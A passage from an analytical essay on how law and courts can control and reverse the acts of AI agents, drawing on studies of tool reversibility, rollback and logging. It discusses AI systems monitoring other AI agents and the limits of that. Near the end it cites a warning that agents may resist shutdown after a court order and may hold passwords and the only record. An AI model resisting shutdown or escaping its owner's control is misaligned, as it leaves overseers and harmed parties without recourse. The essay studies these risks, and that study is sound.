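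He compares the pace of that case with that of the industry. In the first months of 2026, the docket went from entry 1,082, a request for some of Microsoft's chatbot logs, to entry 1,266, an argument about questioning an expert. In the first three months of that year, annualised revenue at Anthropic, another AI company, rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. Four large technology companies planned to invest about as much in AI during 2026 as a medium-sized European economy produces in a year.

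Wilf-Townsend thinks this delay has "loaded the dice", because a judge who could write a plausible opinion for either side on fair use would find it very hard to rule against a practice on which so much money depends. The one copyright ruling that had led to a major payment, a $1.5 billion settlement by Anthropic, was based on the company's use of pirated copies, and Judge Alsup avoided holding that training itself was unlawful.

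That ruling is weak evidence about judges' motives, since the piracy claim may simply have been stronger. The general worry is still sound, and it fits the Dakota Access pipeline case, where oil kept flowing after the tribe had won. But executives made these decisions over several years without AI delegates, and they still moved faster than the courts.

Delay does not always favour the side using AI. Hospitals and insurers unsure about their liability may hold off using it. Courts can also move quickly, as one did when it granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against the Defense Department's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. Wilf-Townsend would rely less on private lawsuits to settle basic legal questions, and more on regulators, independent auditors and clear rules that companies can follow in advance.

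### Rewarding, watching and punishing a delegate

Employers control human agents by rewarding, monitoring and punishing them. Kolt argues that all three methods are poorly suited to AI agents. A share of the profits gives a manager a reason to increase them, but money doesn't motivate an AI agent unless someone designs the agent to seek it. An AI agent's failures also often come from incompetence in unfamiliar situations, which a bonus would not fix.

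Monitoring an agent is harder when it works faster than people can follow. If a person has to check every act, the owner loses much of the benefit of delegating. Developers are therefore working on AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Kolt considers this promising but dangerous, because the monitor can have the same faults as the agent, and people who trust the monitor will delegate more. Even when a monitor identifies a problem, someone still has to stop it.

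Fines and prison do not deter software. An owner can switch an agent off, but that may be disruptive if important work depends on it. Designing agents to care about their own money or freedom would make them easier to threaten, but it would also give them interests that conflict with their owner's and a reason to resist being switched off.

This argument is convincing about the agent, but a court would normally deal with the owner, who does care about money and can go to prison. Kolt also wants the law to assign liability for what agents do. Shavell's conditions would then apply as they do to any company, so liability would work badly when the owner cannot pay or nobody can trace the harm. Delegates make both problems more likely, because a small firm could use them to do damage on a scale that used to require a large one.

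### Does an undo command undo the act?

The best reply to the argument from speed is probably that many digital acts come with a way to reverse them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) examines how far this is true by sorting 536 tools that AI agents can use, such as commands to edit a file or send a message, into five classes.

| Class | What recovery involves | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the tool changes nothing outside the agent | 333 |
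| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state, without anyone's help and before an outsider has seen or acted on the change | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further step that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or effort without a clear limit | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works, as with disclosure or the destruction of the only copy | 115 |

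Of the 203 tools that change something, 115, or 57 per cent, are rated irreversible. If a delegate used all 203 equally often, about 12,200 of the 21,600 acts in the model would be permanent. Real delegates will not use them equally often, so this is only an illustration. The ratings are drafts that the researchers prepared with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148, again with AI suggestions, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 put the tool in a class that was harder to undo.

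The experiments are more informative than the ratings. In one set, an agent edited a file and the researchers tried to remove the edit. Restoring a saved copy worked perfectly if nobody had changed the file since. If a colleague had later changed another paragraph, restoring the copy erased the colleague's work every time. A second method compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit, which preserved the colleague's work. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

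The database tests had similar results. After an agent created a table and another user added a row to it, deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also destroyed the other user's row. Programmers use Git to record successive versions of their work, and its usual undo command steps back one version. When a colleague had saved a version after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's version from the top of the record and left the agent's in place.

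The researchers chose these small, artificial tests to probe particular claims, so the tests cannot show how often recovery fails in real systems. The later changes also came one at a time. If many delegates in an office edited the same records at once, their changes would be harder to untangle.

A judge faces the same problem with the couple who bought the plot next to Hale's house, and has to remove the unlawful part and leave the rest.

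Zhai and colleagues propose a rule for software agents to follow when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. The agent looks for the earliest step that conflicts with the new instructions and has lasting effects. It keeps everything before that step, undoes or compensates for the rest, and continues from there. In tests on simulated jobs such as planning a trip, the rule gave results as good as starting again and wasted less than a tenth as many steps.

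Their method also has a limit that no better algorithm can remove. If an agent has taken an irreversible step that conflicts with the new instructions, it cannot fully satisfy them. They write that an agent's "flexibility is bounded by its reversibility" and define a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. They argue that the rest of the tools determine how many steps will be hard to correct. That holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with 99 harmless tools and one for making payments would have a ratio of 99%, but most of its steps could still be payments.

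Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable, since the agent can send a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible. Both are right about some emails, because a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but cannot undo the leak of a trade secret.

### How much work has gone into rollback?

Developers could presumably build better recovery tools, but few researchers have worked on the problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. Only 27 included any form of rollback, the fewest for any of the ten operations tracked.

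Even that number makes the field look better than it is, because it combines correcting an agent's own memory, backing out of a half-finished task and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Reversing outside effects matters most in a lawsuit, and Ding and colleagues found it rarer still. Common tests for agents do not measure it. They count a payment as correct if it completes the task, even if the information behind it later turns out to be wrong and nobody can trace what it led to. However, the survey covers published research, and companies may have recovery tools they have not written about.

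It also found that when a user asks an agent to forget a fact, the agent may delete the original entry but keep an earlier summary that still contains the fact. In the Scientology case, the Supreme Court held only that a judge could order the government to return or destroy its copies of the tapes. A similar order against a delegate that had read a rival's secrets could be more effective, because software, unlike a tax official, can in principle forget completely. But the owner would have to find every summary and copy, and the rival would need some way to check.

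### Do logs make reversal easier?

Software can record every act as it happens, whereas people forget what they did and some lie about it. Complete records let stock exchanges cancel thousands of trades in an evening. A judge with a delegate's full log could see what it did and in what order, which would be much better evidence than most human testimony.

But a log does not reverse anything. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers, to see which safeguards they clearly described. Of these, 37 described records of what the agent did, two described a way to recover from a wrong act, and one described a way for someone to challenge an act. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their technical detail, so a more typical selection might describe even fewer safeguards. As with the rollback survey, their count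 excludes undisclosed safeguards.

Their more important point is that the operator may have a perfect log while the person whose booking the agent cancelled has no notice, no reference number and nowhere to complain. Services Australia was in much the same position after the Medicare breach. In the model, logs mainly shorten the time from complaint to order. They shorten the time to discovery only if someone outside the company can see them, or if the law requires the company to review them and report what it finds.

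### Could AI make the courts faster too?

AI could also help plaintiffs by reading a million lines of logs, sorting 21,600 acts into a dozen types and drafting a complaint much faster than a lawyer could. Wilf-Townsend adds that judges already have ways to speed up cases, even complex ones, and should reconsider how much delay is justified to gather extra evidence. If better tools cut the nine days in the model to one, the delegate would complete 2,400 acts instead of 21,600.

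Part of the delay is useful, though, because the other side needs time to read and answer the complaint, and an order made without an answer is more likely to be wrong. A court that used software to freeze a company's accounts within seconds would create finished acts of its own, because the company might fail before anyone reviewed the order. Michigan's automated fraud findings did this kind of damage.

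A very short automatic pause, like the one that ended the flash crash, is easier to justify. Under Posner's formula, even a weak complaint could justify pausing a delegate for an hour, because the harm from a wrongful pause that short is usually small. The owner would need to have accepted the rules for the pause beforehand. There would also need to be a limit on how often one person could request it, or a competitor could keep a lawful delegate switched off by complaining repeatedly.

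None of this helps with acts that nobody has discovered. In the 84-day example, 201,600 acts would already be done even if a court ruled instantly.

### Delegates that obey the law

Owners might avoid many of these lawsuits by using delegates that refuse to break the law. Desai and Riedl are much more optimistic than Kolt in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026). They think it is a mistake to discipline software as though it were an employee, because engineers can restrict it directly. An agent deals with other companies mostly through interfaces that those companies control, so an airline's booking system, for example, can reject an order for 1,000 seats. They also suggest that agents should explain their plans before acting, so that users can correct them, and explain mistakes afterwards, so that users know when and how to reverse them.

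An earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), describes how training already leads many models to refuse harmful requests, and proposes adding two duties that the law imposes on human agents. One is loyalty, which would stop a shopping agent from choosing a more expensive product because the agent's maker has a deal with the seller. The other is disclosure, which would require the agent to tell outsiders whom it is acting for.

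These measures would probably prevent many accidents, such as the shopping agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs. They would do less about a deliberate *fait accompli*, because a loyal delegate serves its owner. A delegate loyal to the developer would have found a demolition crew sooner. Disclosure would help Hale more, because she would at least know whom to sue. As Riedl and Desai acknowledge, a malicious user may be able to run a model without the training.

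A delegate also cannot follow a ruling that no court has made. Many of the disputes over tariffs, dismissals and the ballroom were about what the law was, and judges disagreed about it to the end. A customs delegate in 2025 would have had a president's order to collect the tariffs and no final judgment against them. A delegate designed to stop whenever the law was uncertain would do very little, and one designed to carry on would have collected the $166 billion just as efficiently.

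Designers could instead make delegates prefer reversible acts and leave the irreversible ones until last. This seems more promising, because the delegate does not have to predict who would win a lawsuit. It could negotiate a sale, prepare the documents and hold the money in escrow. It would then transfer the property only after giving the neighbours a week to object. Zhai and colleagues suggest changing the tools that delegates use, for example by adding a cancel option to services that lack one.

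The delegate would sometimes misjudge what is reversible, as the disagreement over email suggests. Waiting also puts an owner at a disadvantage against rivals who do not wait, so the owner may decide against it. A developer who wants a house demolished before Monday would turn off the delegate's preference for waiting. A legal duty to pause before irreversible acts would address that problem better than a design choice, at least for owners who expect someone to enforce it.

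All of these replies assume that the owner can stop the delegate when a judge says so. Kolt warns that some agents may be able to resist being shut down. If one did, the count in the model would keep rising after the order. A judge could fine the owner, but the fine would achieve nothing if the owner had lost control. Banks and other companies could cut off the delegate's access to their systems, which would limit what it did next. Recovering what it had already taken would be harder, because the delegate might hold the passwords and the only complete record.
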